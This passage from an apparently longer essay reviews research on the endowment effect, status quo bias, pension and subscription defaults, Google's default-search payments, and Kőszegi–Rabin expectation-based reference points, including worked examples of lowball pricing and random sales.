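John List challenged the endowment effect on different grounds in 2003. At a sports card show, he gave each person one of two pieces of memorabilia of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. About 45 percent of professional dealers swapped, close to the half that standard theory predicts, but only about 23 percent of ordinary collectors did. Collectors who frequently traded behaved more like the dealers.

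Kahneman and colleagues had already made an exception for goods held for resale, so the dealers' behaviour alone does not refute them. But in 2004 List repeated the test with mugs and chocolate bars, which the dealers did not sell, and experienced traders again swapped about half the time. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard later found that people lost their reluctance to trade after being made to trade in practice rounds. They attribute this reluctance to inexperienced people's fear that trading itself will go wrong. A trial customer may have the same fear about sending a parcel back.

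Researchers also disagree about what causes the gap when it does appear. In one experiment, people who already had a mug would pay about as much for a second one as other owners asked for theirs. Loss aversion can't explain this, since buying a second mug doesn't mean giving one up, so owning a thing may make people like it more. Other theories are that owners refuse to sell below the market price because it feels like a bad deal, or that people are attached to what they expect to keep. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, asked a representative sample of Americans for buying and selling prices for a lottery. The two prices were almost unrelated, and people with larger gaps were not more loss averse on other measures.

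Untrained people in ordinary conditions usually show the gap, but it is fragile, and loss aversion probably explains only part of it.

### How much of a trial's profit comes from ownership

Attachment can only persuade customers to keep a product if they already value it at a little less than its price. In the headphones example, if λ is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the customers who value the headphones at $80 would give them up for $96, so they take the $100 refund. The shop still earns $800 from its keenest customers but spends $2,000 on 80 returns, so the trial loses $1,200. The factor of two from the mug experiments is probably too high for shoppers who regularly order clothes and send them back, because they are used to giving things up.

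For clothes and shoes, learning about fit probably explains far more of the profit than ownership does. For subscriptions that renew automatically, forgetting and the effort of cancelling are likely to matter more than ownership. Ownership is most likely to affect sales of things that people buy rarely, can judge quickly and use every day at home, such as a rug or a television. Even there, it is more likely to change close decisions than to create most of the sales.

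A retailer could measure the effect by giving two groups the same product to use for the same length of time. It would tell one group that they already owned the product and could return it for a full refund, and the other that it was on loan. At the end, everyone would have to choose between keeping the product and taking its price in cash, and the retailer would collect any returns. Both groups would have learned the same things about the product and nobody could forget to decide, so if more of the owners kept it, the difference would show how many sales came from ownership.

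## Defaults and customers who do not switch, from 1988

Customers may keep a product because they have grown attached to it or because they never get round to returning it. In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named the general tendency to stick with the current option "status quo bias" and looked for it in questionnaires, health plans and pensions. A seller can profit from this bias by making its most profitable option the one that continues unless the customer acts.

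### The 1988 experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked 486 students, mostly first-year MBAs, to make a set of imaginary decisions, including how to invest an inheritance. Some students inherited money and chose among four investments. Others inherited a portfolio that already held a large amount of one of the four, and could change it at almost no cost. Among the students who inherited money, 32 percent chose municipal bonds, compared with 47 percent of those who already held the bonds and 21 percent of those who held something else.

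Across all the questions of this kind, a simple rule fitted the answers fairly well. If a share n of people choose an option when nothing is the status quo, then about

0.17 + 0.83n

choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83n when something else is. An option that half of people would pick in a neutral choice therefore gets about 59 percent as the status quo, and one that 10 percent would pick gets about 25 percent. Unpopular options gain the most, which suits a seller whose most profitable plan is one that few customers would choose.

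The students had no money at stake, and many of the groups were small. The replication mentioned earlier, *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021), used larger groups, and the question that failed to replicate was the choice of car colour. That failure weakens Samuelson and Zeckhauser's case that loss aversion is not the only cause of the bias, because the question mentions no gains or losses. They can still cite a question about dividing a road-safety budget, which also mentions no gains or losses and replicated well. But people answering it may have assumed that officials had good reasons for the current division.

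### Health plans and pension funds

In 1980, 62 percent of the Harvard employees enrolled in a health plan had Blue Cross/Blue Shield. Four more plans became available over the next five years, and new employees increasingly chose other plans. Existing employees mostly kept the plans they had. Among employees aged 42 to 51 in 1986, 43 percent of those who had enrolled before 1980 had standard Blue Cross cover, compared with 23 percent of those who had enrolled in the previous two years. Fewer than 4 percent of employees changed plans that year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated that about ten times as many would have had to switch for existing employees' choices to resemble new employees' choices.

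Long-standing patients may have good reason to stay with their health plan, since a new plan can mean a new doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its plan that still let members choose their own doctors, 466 members moved to it in the first year. They were willing to fill in a form for a familiar alternative, so paperwork was probably not the main obstacle to switching.

The pension data are weaker evidence of a bias. Once a year, members of TIAA-CREF, which ran pensions for American college teachers, could change at no cost how they split new contributions between a share fund and a safer fund. Only 28 percent had ever done so, over an average membership of 12 years. But new members of most ages split their money much as existing members did, so it is hard to say that many existing members had the wrong split.

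### Automatic pension enrolment

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large American company that changed the default for its 401(k), a pension account into which employees pay part of their wages. Until April 1998, new employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. After that, the company enrolled them automatically at 3 percent of pay, in a low-risk money market fund, unless they opted out. Among employees who had worked there for 3 to 15 months, 86 percent of those hired under the new system took part, compared with 37 percent of those hired in the year before the change.

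The default also influenced how much people saved. Of the participants hired under the new system, 76 percent paid in exactly 3 percent, compared with about 10 percent of earlier participants. Madrian and Shea calculated that about 53 percent of the new employees would have been paying 3 percent if automatic enrolment had affected only people who would otherwise have saved nothing. The actual figure was 65 percent, so about one new employee in eight ended up at 3 percent instead of the rate they would have chosen, which in most cases was probably higher.

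Once an employee had worked there for a year, the company added 50 cents to each dollar they saved, up to 6 percent of pay. An employee earning $40,000 who stayed at the default of 3 percent instead of saving 6 percent would have missed $600 a year in company contributions, which the company would have kept. Three percent was the usual default at the time, so the company may not have chosen it to save money.

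Average contributions across all new employees, including those who saved nothing, still rose from about 2.7 to 3.8 percent of pay. But Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea's warning that after only a few years, people who stayed at the default could have saved less in total than under a plan that made them choose.

Other experiments have found similar effects on participation. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50 percent employer match would have. In *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings*, Berk, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that automatic enrolment raised participation among British employees by 48 percentage points a year and a half after they started work,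 although average balances were only £193 higher.

### Why later estimates are smaller

A default can greatly affect participation in a savings plan but have only a small effect on wealth. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early research did, suggests that the policies raised saving by 2.6 percent of income. When Choi and colleagues tracked the money over time, they estimated an increase of only 0.6 percent of income.

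They give four reasons. Employees who had to sign up gradually caught up. Many people opted out of the yearly increases, and only 40 percent of those still at their firm accepted the first one. Some employees left before they could keep their employer's contributions. People who changed jobs withdrew 42 percent of their balances as cash. The last two reasons affect retirement savings, but they don't mean that defaults have less influence on what people choose.

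*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 American pension plans and a British survey, and also found that large gains after 12 months had become modest by 36 months. Choukhmane's model can explain the behaviour if changing the contribution rate feels like a cost of about $250, whereas earlier estimates ran to thousands of dollars. His estimate is lower because workers who don't enrol now can make up for it by saving more later, so they lose little by waiting. Customers with an unwanted subscription can't make up for the months they have already paid for, so they have more reason to act.

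Another problem with research on nudges in general is that journals tend to publish successes. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for missing studies and reduced this to 0.04. In the category that includes defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. Both of these estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect or with one above 0.4.

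Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the correction assumes a symmetrical spread of true effects. Under that assumption, an average close to zero would mean that about as many nudges are harmful as helpful, and that researchers left most of the harmful ones unpublished. The same data would also fit if most nudges had very little effect and a few had a large one. Automatic enrolment is probably one of those few. A rise from 37 to 86 percent in one company's records is too large to be explained by selective publication, but it doesn't show that a pre-ticked box on a shopping site has a comparable effect.

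### Telling the causes apart

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, show that the best default for employees depends on whether they stay with it because of procrastination, inattention, anchoring or the effort of opting out. A firm or regulator could distinguish the main explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Reason for staying | Observation that would point to it |
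|---|---|
| Effort of switching | More customers leave when the form is shorter, starting with those who have most to gain |
| Inattention | More leave after a simple reminder, with the same form |
| Procrastination | Customers who already say they want to leave do so only when they face a deadline |
| Implied advice | The default loses its influence when customers learn that someone picked it at random |
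| Too many options | Customers who would leave for a single alternative stay when they have ten |
| Loss aversion | Customers who have to make a choice, and know that their starting option was random, still favour it |

Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2016), in *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias*, tested in a laboratory whether having more options makes people more likely to keep the status quo. People who turned it down when they had few lotteries to choose from often kept it when they had many. Loss aversion alone can't explain this, because extra options don't make it more painful to give up the status quo. But the status quo also affected choices between the other options. Starting with a fairly risky lottery led some people to switch to a much riskier one. Someone who was only avoiding a hard decision would have kept the lottery they had, so the starting point must also have changed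 what people wanted.

Blumenstock and colleagues ran further experiments to separate the causes in Afghanistan, and attributed the effect largely to the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans and to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. A person with present bias puts off an hour of paperwork today even if the later benefit would be worth many times the effort.

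Some people also keep a default because they take it as advice. Madrian and Shea concluded that many employees saw the default as a recommendation from the company. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes an analysis of many experiments that partly supported the idea that defaults work better when they look like an endorsement, are easier to keep than to leave, or make people feel they already own the option. Customers have less reason to trust a seller's recommendation than an employer's, so implied advice probably has less effect in shops.

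Loss aversion seems to matter less for pensions and subscriptions than for the coffee mugs in the endowment experiments. It could matter more when people have to answer. In the car insurance question described earlier, everyone had to say which policy they wanted, so neither forgetting nor delay can explain why the default made such a difference.

### What automatic renewal earns

Automatic renewal turns a customer's delay into revenue. The extra revenue from each customer is

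R = f × m,

where f is the monthly fee and m is the number of unwanted months that the customer can be expected to pay for before acting. If a customer who no longer wants the service has the same chance q of cancelling before each payment, then m = (1 − q)/q. With a fee of $12 and a 20 percent chance of cancelling, m is 4 and the seller earns an extra $48.

Suppose a service costs almost nothing to supply and sells for $12 a month, and 1,000 people take a free first month. After that month, 300 want to pay for another ten months and 700 don't want to continue. If the service stopped whenever a customer failed to confirm the next month, and everyone who wanted it remembered to confirm, the seller would earn $36,000. With automatic renewal, the 1,000 customers also pay for an average of four months each that they don't want, which adds $48,000.

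Some people will expect this and refuse the trial. If 30 percent of each group refuse, the seller still earns $58,800 with automatic renewal. But if customers have a 50 percent chance of cancelling before each payment, they pay for only one unwanted month on average. With the same refusals, the seller then earns $33,600, less than it would without automatic renewal. Sellers therefore have a reason to make cancelling harder, a practice that regulators have tried to restrict.

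Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment-card records to measure the effect of inertia on ten popular subscription services. When a bank replaces a lost or expired card, a subscription that would otherwise renew automatically may stop unless the customer enters the new details. Many more customers dropped their subscriptions at these times than at others. From this pattern, they estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14 percent and more than 200 percent, depending on the service.

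Some of the customers who dropped out may still have wanted the service but not updated their card. If so, the jump in cancellations alone would overstate how many people had been paying for something they didn't want. It also doesn't show how many had forgotten the subscription and how many kept putting off the decision.

Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain tested whether customers foresee their own inertia. In a field experiment with a large European newspaper, they randomly varied whether a trial subscription would renew or end automatically. Of the readers who would have taken a trial that ended automatically, between 24 and 36 percent did not take one that renewed. With automatic renewal, the newspaper kept more of its trial readers as paying subscribers at first, but people who saw that offer were about 10 percent less likely to subscribe at any point over the next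 two years.

Readers who did not take the trial avoided unwanted payments but missed something they would have liked. The newspaper also lost some of them as later customers. A seller that looks only at revenue in the months after a trial will therefore overestimate what automatic renewal is worth.

### Google's payments for default search

Search engines are free to use, so the value of users who don't switch is reflected in what companies pay to be the default. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion to Apple, Samsung, mobile carriers, browser developers and others under agreements that made it the default on their products. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022.

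In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive agreements of this kind. About half of American searches went through the browsers and devices that the agreements covered. Google had projected that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on Apple devices if it were no longer the default there. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing handled about 80 percent of searches, although its share of the overall market was small.

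The figure for Edge partly reflects who uses it, since people who prefer Google may choose a different browser. Users also switch away from a default if they dislike it enough. When Mozilla made Yahoo the default in Firefox in 2014, many people changed back to Google, and Mozilla made Google the default again in 2017.

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues ran an experiment with American desktop users to separate some of the reasons people stay with a search engine. Making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of changing a setting explains little. The researchers paid other users to try Bing for two weeks. Those users came to think better of it, and 33 percent wanted to keep it. When the researchers changed the default to Bing for a third group, many people never changed it back, which suggests that they weren't paying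 much attention to which engine they used.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that if users had accurate beliefs and no inertia, Bing's share would rise by 15 percentage points and the average user would be better off by about $6 a year. By that estimate, the average user loses little, and most would choose Google anyway. Google's competitors lose far more because they miss out on so many potential users.

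The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default positions. In September 2025 he refused both. He reasoned that ending the payments could badly hurt browser developers and phone makers, and that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. He banned exclusive agreements and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but he did not require screens that ask users to choose a search engine. In December 2025 he limited default agreements to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February.

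Yearly agreements give competitors more chances to bid for the default, but Google can probably outbid them because it earns more from each search. The experiment suggests that competitors could instead pay users directly to try a different engine. If a two-week trial cost $10 a person and a third of people stayed, each lasting user would cost about $30.

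## Expectations as the reference point, from 2006

*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) proposed that an agent's reference point is what they expect, rather than the status quo. It is hard to tell which one is the reference point when the two coincide. A subscriber who never gets round to cancelling usually expects to keep the subscription, and someone who has just received a mug usually expects to take it home. If the proposal is right, a seller can move a customer's reference point by changing what the customer expects, without giving them anything to hold, own or opt out of.

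Kőszegi and Rabin argue that when people's expectations differ from the status quo, expectations fit everyday experience better as the reference point. Someone who misses a concert she had expected to attend is disappointed, although she has lost nothing she already had.

### Consumption utility and gain–loss utility

In the model, utility has two parts. Consumption utility is what an outcome is worth in itself, which is all that a classical agent cares about. Gain–loss utility comes from comparing the outcome with the reference point. The agent makes this comparison separately in each dimension, such as shoes and money. For an outcome c and a reference point r, total utility is

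u(c | r) = Σ m_k(c_k) + Σ μ(m_k(c_k) − m_k(r_k)),

where m_k is consumption utility in dimension k. In the simplest version, μ multiplies every gain by η and every loss by ηλ. The weight η shows how much gain–loss utility matters compared with consumption utility, and λ is the factor by which losses outweigh gains.

Suppose η is 1 and λ is 3. An unexpected extra dollar raises the agent's utility by 2, with 1 from spending it and 1 from the feeling of gain. An unexpected loss of a dollar lowers it by 4. Losses therefore weigh twice as much as gains overall, even though λ is 3, and that ratio is close to the average in published research.

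The model's predictions depend on what counts as a dimension. In the working-paper version of *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2004) imagine a customer who expects six ounces of one brand of orange juice. She can swap it for eight ounces of another brand that she likes equally well. If each brand is a separate dimension and an ounce is worth 1, she loses 24 and gains 16, so she refuses. If she thinks of both as juice, she gains two ounces and loses nothing. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend defining dimensions by the kind of experience, and concede that this takes psychological judgement.

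An agent who is unsure what will happen compares the outcome with each outcome she thought possible. If she expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50, half of the comparison is with $0, which adds 25, and half is with $100, which subtracts 75 because losses here count three times as much as gains. Together they come to −50, which cancels out the value of the $50.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that expectations are rational, meaning that the agent correctly predicts both the prices she may face and how she will respond to them. Her reference point is the expectations she held between first thinking about the decision and shortly before the outcome. Although beliefs can change at once, feelings take longer to adjust, so someone who learns that a long-expected $100 is not coming will still feel the loss five minutes later.

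### Why experienced traders show no endowment effect

In the mug experiments, the owners had no reason to think they would give up their mugs until the experimenters announced a market. Kőszegi and Rabin treat that announcement as a surprise, so the owners compare a sale with the mug they expected to take home. Kahneman and colleagues had made exceptions for goods held for resale and for ordinary spending. Kőszegi and Rabin explain both by assuming that people's reference point is what they expect. Shopkeepers expect to sell and customers expect to pay, so neither feels the exchange as a loss, but a shopkeeper does feel a loss when a sale fails.

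The same reasoning could explain why experienced dealers at List's sports card show traded so readily, since they were used to parting with things they had just acquired. In Plott and Zeiler's experiment, the subjects bought and sold lotteries in 16 practice rounds before pricing the mugs, and may have come to expect to trade. But the explanation is incomplete. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge in their working paper that the model implies a much smaller gap between buying and selling prices in that experiment, whereas Plott and Zeiler found no gap.

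If the model is right, a home trial should work best on customers who expect to keep the product. Someone who orders three sizes of a shirt and plans to return two should feel no loss when she posts them back.

### Plans that confirm themselves

Since preferences depend on expectations, and rational expectations depend on what the agent will do, the two have to be consistent. A personal equilibrium is a plan that the agent will want to carry out once she expects to carry it out. If U(F | G) is the utility of getting F after expecting G, a plan F is a personal equilibrium when

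U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F)

for every alternative F′. A preferred personal equilibrium is the one with the highest U(F | F), which makes it the best plan that the agent can trust herself to follow.

Consider a pair of shoes that is worth $100 to a customer and has a known price of p. With η at 1 and λ at 3, her utility is:

| | She buys | She doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| She expected to buy | 100 − p | p − 300 |
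| She expected not to buy | 200 − 4p | 0 |

If she expected to buy and doesn't, she gains p dollars and loses shoes worth $100, and the loss counts three times as much as an equal gain. So she buys at any price up to $200. If she expected not to buy, the money she would spend counts as the loss, so she buys only below $50. Between $50 and $200, she does whichever she expected to do. In general, this range runs from (1+η)/(1+ηλ) to (1+ηλ)/(1+η) times what the shoes are worth to her.

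When a customer does what she expected to do, she feels no gains or losses, so buying is worth 100 − p and not buying is worth 0. If she follows her preferred plan, she therefore buys only at prices up to $100, as a classical agent would. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that the preferred plan matches the classical choice whenever neither the options nor their outcomes are uncertain.

A weak expectation may not be enough to make her overpay. At a price of $150, she buys only if she had thought she was at least 80 percent likely to buy. At $75, which is a good deal for her, about 29 percent is enough.

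### The attachment and comparison effects

The attachment effect is the rise in what a person will pay for a good when she expects to get it. Suppose the customer thinks there is a chance q that the shop will give her the shoes for free, and that otherwise they will be far too expensive. The shop then unexpectedly asks for p. If she buys, she gets 100 − p in consumption utility, a loss of 3p in money and, to the extent that she expected no shoes, a gain of 100(1 − q). If she refuses, she feels a loss of 300q. She buys if p is at most 50 + 50q. For shoes worth v, the general condition is

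p ≤ v[1 − (1 − q)η(λ − 1)/(1 + ηλ)].

The most she will pay for the shoes rises from $50 when she has no chance of getting them free to $75 when she has a 50% chance, and to $100 when she is certain of getting them free. She expected to spend nothing in every case, so only her attachment to the shoes has changed.

The comparison effect works against the seller, because expecting a low price makes a higher one feel like a loss. Suppose the customer is certain that she will buy the shoes for p_L, and the shop then asks for p. Buying gives her 100 − p, less a loss of 3(p − p_L). Refusing gives her p_L − 300. She buys if p is at most 100 + p_L/2, or in general if

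p ≤ v + p_L × η(λ − 1)/(1 + ηλ).

A customer who expected to pay $20 will pay up to $110, and one who expected to pay $60 will pay up to $130. If a shop lowers a price at which the customer already expected to buy, it reduces the most she will pay on another day, which is the reverse of a discount's usual effect.

### The car dealer's lowball offer

Some car dealers promise a very low price, let the customer get used to the idea of buying, and then raise the price, a tactic known as throwing a lowball. Kőszegi and Rabin explain that these dealers are betting that the customer's attachment to the idea of buying will outweigh the unfavorable comparison with the promised price.

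Suppose a car is worth $20,000 to a customer and the dealer wants $22,000. If he says so at the start, she sensibly plans not to buy and stays at home. If he promises $18,000, she plans to buy, and the most she will pay rises to $20,000 plus half of the promised price, or $29,000. When he then asks for $22,000, she pays it. By her own calculation, paying $22,000 and refusing the car are both worse than never having heard the offer.

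The promise can also be too low. If the dealer wants $27,000 but first promises a price of $12,000, the customer will pay at most $26,000, and he loses the sale. He does best to promise a price just below what the car is worth to her, because she will then plan to buy it and the final price won't look so bad. Kőszegi and Rabin suppose that dealers learn from experience which combinations work.

These figures probably overstate what a dealer can gain. The customer may be able to buy a similar car elsewhere, and may be angry about the broken promise. A lowball also depends on a lie, unlike an unrequested parcel with an honest bill. The customer knows the true price by the time she pays, but the false one has already changed what she wants.

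### Who chooses the plan

When the customer would follow through on either plan, buying or not buying, her tastes alone don't determine what she will do. A seller who can convince her that she will buy the shoes can charge up to $200, and at that price she ends up $100 worse off than if she had planned not to buy. Kőszegi and Rabin note in their working paper that marketers have good reason to make sure that their clients end up in the "right" equilibrium. A competitor who wants her to save her money for something else could gain by convincing her that she won't buy. If the shoes were priced at $60, she would then miss a purchase that would have left her $40 better off.

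Advertising is one way to influence the plan. Karle and Schumacher (2017), in *Advertising and attachment*, model a monopolist whose customers don't yet know how well a product suits them. The advertising is truthful, but it changes what customers expect and so what they will pay. *Creating Attachment through Advertising* reports that customers will pay most when the seller discloses only some of the product's features, probably because people the product won't suit can still look forward to owning it. Partial disclosure leaves customers worse off, so a law requiring fuller information could help them.

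People can also use the mechanism on themselves. In *Goal Setting as a Self-Regulation Mechanism*, Suvorov and van de Ven (2008) study someone who sets a goal for a task that takes effort now and brings a reward later. Suppose avoiding the effort is worth 60 to her and the reward is worth 100, but present bias makes the reward feel like only 50 when it is time to start. Without a goal, she doesn't do the task. If she expects to do it, skipping it still saves her 60 but feels like losing 150, so she does it. But a goal can be too rigid. When people don't know in advance how hard a task will be, their best credible goal may be to do it every time, including on days when the effort is not worth it.

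Low expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a patient person, who values the reward at the full 100, faces the same task. If she expects not to do it, the effort feels like a loss of 180 on top of its cost of 60, while the reward is worth 100 and feels like a gain of another 100. The total is −40, so she doesn't do the task, though it would have left her 40 better off had she expected to do it. *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (Kőszegi, 2009) describes a similar trap without relying on loss aversion. A person who is pessimistic about her life becomes lethargic and doesn't study or exercise, so her life turns out as badly as she expected.

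One objection is that a rational agent would pick her best plan. Kőszegi and Rabin largely accept this, because people are free to make any plan they will follow through. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (2008), they again assume that people choose their favourite credible plan, and explore when weaker assumptions about rationality would justify this.

Kőszegi's own article gives a reason for doubt. In his more general model, a person forms her expectations before she acts and can no longer change them when she acts. She does not choose them earlier either, because they have to match what she will do, which in turn depends on them. She may therefore be stuck in the worse equilibrium even though she knows a better one exists.

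Which view is more realistic probably depends on when the customer starts to think about the purchase. If she first considers buying a rug while a salesman unrolls it in her living room, she has had no time to make a plan, and he can influence what she expects more easily than if she had compared rugs for a month. Even a careful planner can fall for a lowball, because her plan was good at the price the dealer promised.

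### When the price is uncertain

Choosing the best plan also offers no protection if only one plan is credible. Kőszegi and Rabin prove in their working paper that only one plan is credible whenever the possible prices are spread widely enough.

Uncertainty about the price sometimes keeps a customer from overpaying. If the shoes cost $200 for certain, a customer who plans to buy them will follow through. If the price is equally likely to be $200 or $150, a customer who had planned to buy at either price would find $200 too painful compared with $150, and would refuse it. But if she expects to refuse half the time, she is less attached to the shoes and no longer wants them at $150 either. The only equilibrium is never to buy. A seller who relies on an instilled expectation to charge far more than a product is worth should therefore avoid hinting at a discount.

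At lower prices, uncertainty can instead lead her to buy. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anything between $49 and $119. She would buy below $50 whatever she expected, so she can't credibly plan never to buy. Knowing that she might buy makes her slightly attached to the shoes, so she becomes willing to pay slightly more than $50. That makes a purchase more likely, which increases her attachment, and so on until she buys at every price up to $119. If the lowest price had been $50, never buying would have remained an equilibrium, so the seller needs only a very small chance of a price below $50 to start the process.

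The customer can end up worse off even though no other plan is credible. Kőszegi and Rabin's example has two equally likely prices, zero and half of what the shoes are worth. The only equilibrium is to buy at both. For shoes worth $100, the average price is $25, so she gains $75 in consumption utility. But a quarter of her comparisons set a price of $50 against an expected price of zero, and another quarter do the reverse. Together they cost her

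¼ × 50 × η(λ − 1) = 12.5η(λ − 1).

This exceeds $75 once η(λ − 1) is greater than 6. She would then be better off if she could not buy the shoes at all, but she can't plan to turn them down when they are free.

With η at 1, that requires a λ above 7, so losses would have to weigh more than four times as much as gains overall, and few people are likely to be that loss averse. The wider range of prices, however, does harm at ordinary levels of loss aversion. Between $49 and $119 the average price is $84, which leaves the customer a surplus of $16. With λ at 3, the comparisons between possible prices reduce that by the equivalent of about $23, so she expects to end up about $7 worse off. Later models of random sales, in which the shop chooses the prices to maximise its profit, start from the same trap.

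The customer can best protect herself by making the purchase impossible before she starts expecting to buy, for example by staying away from the shop. Once she is inside, buying is her best response to what she has come to expect.

### When the choice itself resets the reference point

So far, the agent has made her final choice shortly before the outcome, when it is too late to change her expectations. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin consider people who commit themselves long in advance, as most buyers of insurance do. By the time the outcome arrives, they have become used to their choice, so it sets the reference point as well as the outcome. A choice F is then a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium if

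U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F′)

for every alternative F′. The difference from an ordinary personal equilibrium is on the right-hand side, where the agent now compares F′ with the expectation of F′ and not with the expectation of F.

A customer who could commit in this way would promise herself not to buy the shoes priced between $49 and $119, and would avoid the expected loss. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that people who commit early always do what is best by their own calculation, whereas people who decide at the last minute may not. Customers therefore have a reason to want binding commitments, and some sellers have a reason to keep the decision open.

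Early commitment can also lead to strange choices. Suppose someone offers an agent a free ticket with a 10 percent chance of winning $100. The ticket is worth $10 on average, but with η at 1 and λ at 3, the expected disappointment exceeds the expected pleasure by $18. An agent who has to commit well in advance turns the ticket down, even though it can't lose her money. If she can still take it at the last minute, she does, and is worse off for having had the offer. Kőszegi and Rabin mention the similar case of a prisoner who is more miserable because he has a small chance of release. They also warn that people may not foresee how much a disappointed hope will hurt, in which case they would accept the ticket.

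The model does not specify how quickly new expectations become the reference point, so it is hard to say whether a customer who signs a contract a week before delivery has committed early or late, or how long a car dealer should wait before raising the price.

### Whether choices alone can test the model

Researchers can usually see what people choose but not what they expected. In 2006, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that this leaves the model with almost no testable content. They showed that for choices without risk, personal equilibrium is compatible with any pattern of choices that comes from comparing options in pairs, even if the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

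Freeman (2013), in *Revealed Preference Foundations of Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence*, answered them by adding risk and assuming that people choose their preferred personal equilibrium. He derived axioms that people's choices must satisfy if the model is correct, so an observer who knows only the choices can still reject the model. Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, reduced the conditions to three for a version with no assumptions about the form of the utility function. Freeman (2019), in *Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence and Choice Under Risk*, again found testable restrictions on choices between risky options.

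In one of Freeman's examples, a man named Larry is loss-averse, with η = 1 and λ = 3. Offered $1,000 for certain or a coin flip that pays $2,900 or nothing, Larry takes the $1,000. If he is also offered a third option, which pays nothing half the time, $2,000 a quarter of the time and $4,100 a quarter of the time, he doesn't choose it, but he switches from the $1,000 to the coin flip.

With the new option available, Larry can't credibly plan to take the certain $1,000, because if he expected it, the large prize would tempt him at the last minute. Of the two gambles that remain, the coin flip is the better one to expect. By his own calculation, possible disappointment cancels out the coin flip's entire value, so adding an option he never takes leaves him worse off by the equivalent of $1,000. This is exploitation only if somebody gains from it, and whoever funds the coin flip pays $1,450 on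 average instead of $1,000. But a counterparty with cheaper prizes might be able to profit by adding a tempting option to the menu.

*A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence* (Masatlioglu and Raymond, 2016) studies the version in which the choice resets the reference point. If gains and losses count in proportion to their size and the agent never picks a plainly worse option, this version coincides exactly with the overlap between two older theories. One is rank-dependent utility, in which people give an outcome more or less weight depending on how it ranks among the possibilities. An observer who sees only such an agent's choices therefore can't tell whether the agent fears disappointment or gives too much weight to bad outcomes. This matters for exploitation because a seller can change what people expect more easily than how they weigh probabilities.

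*On the existence of personal equilibria* (2025) extends the theory by proving that investors who trade over several periods can have a personal equilibrium even in markets where they can't insure against every risk. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, replaces the theory's central assumption by deriving the reference point from the agent's utility maximisation over the possible outcomes, without any equilibrium of expectations. A counterparty could move such an agent's reference point only by changing the outcomes on offer, not by persuading the agent to expect a purchase. Laboratory tests that vary people's expectations but not their options can help decide between the two approaches.

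## Pricing to loss-averse buyers, from 2005

The customer who faced shoe prices between $49 and $119 bought at every price, although she expected to end up worse off. Nobody had chosen those prices to trap her, but a shop that understood its customers could. Since 2005, economists have studied how firms would set prices for people like her.

A 2005 model explained why firms keep prices steady. *Regular prices and sales* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2014) showed that random sales can earn a shop more from the same kind of customer. The results differ because loss aversion gives a shop two opposing incentives. The attachment effect favours unpredictable prices with an occasional bargain, while the comparison effect favours steady prices.

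### Random prices in a simple case

In the model, the shop first commits to a set of prices and to how often it will charge each one. The customer learns this and plans at which prices she will buy. She chooses the plan she likes best among those she would actually carry out, and that plan sets her reference point. The shop then draws a price at random, and she buys or walks away.

The mechanism is easiest to see if she is loss-averse about shoes but not about money, so that paying a dollar too much bothers her exactly as much as saving a dollar pleases her. If she expects to buy with probability q, the most she will pay is

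v[1 + qη(λ − 1)/(1 + η)].

That comes to 100 + 100q dollars for shoes worth $100 to her, when η is 1 and λ is 3. She still pays no more than $100 if the price is fixed.

Suppose the shop instead writes the prices $100, $101 and so on up to $199 on 100 cards and draws one at random. She would buy at $100 even if she had expected not to, so she knows she has at least a 1 percent chance of buying. That raises the most she will pay to $101, so she will buy at $101 too. Her chance of buying is now at least 2 percent, so she will also buy at $102, and the same reasoning continues up to $199. Her only credible plan is to buy at every price, and she pays $149.50 on average for shoes worth $100. If the shop spreads its prices evenly from $100 to $200, the average is $150.

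### Many sale prices and one regular price

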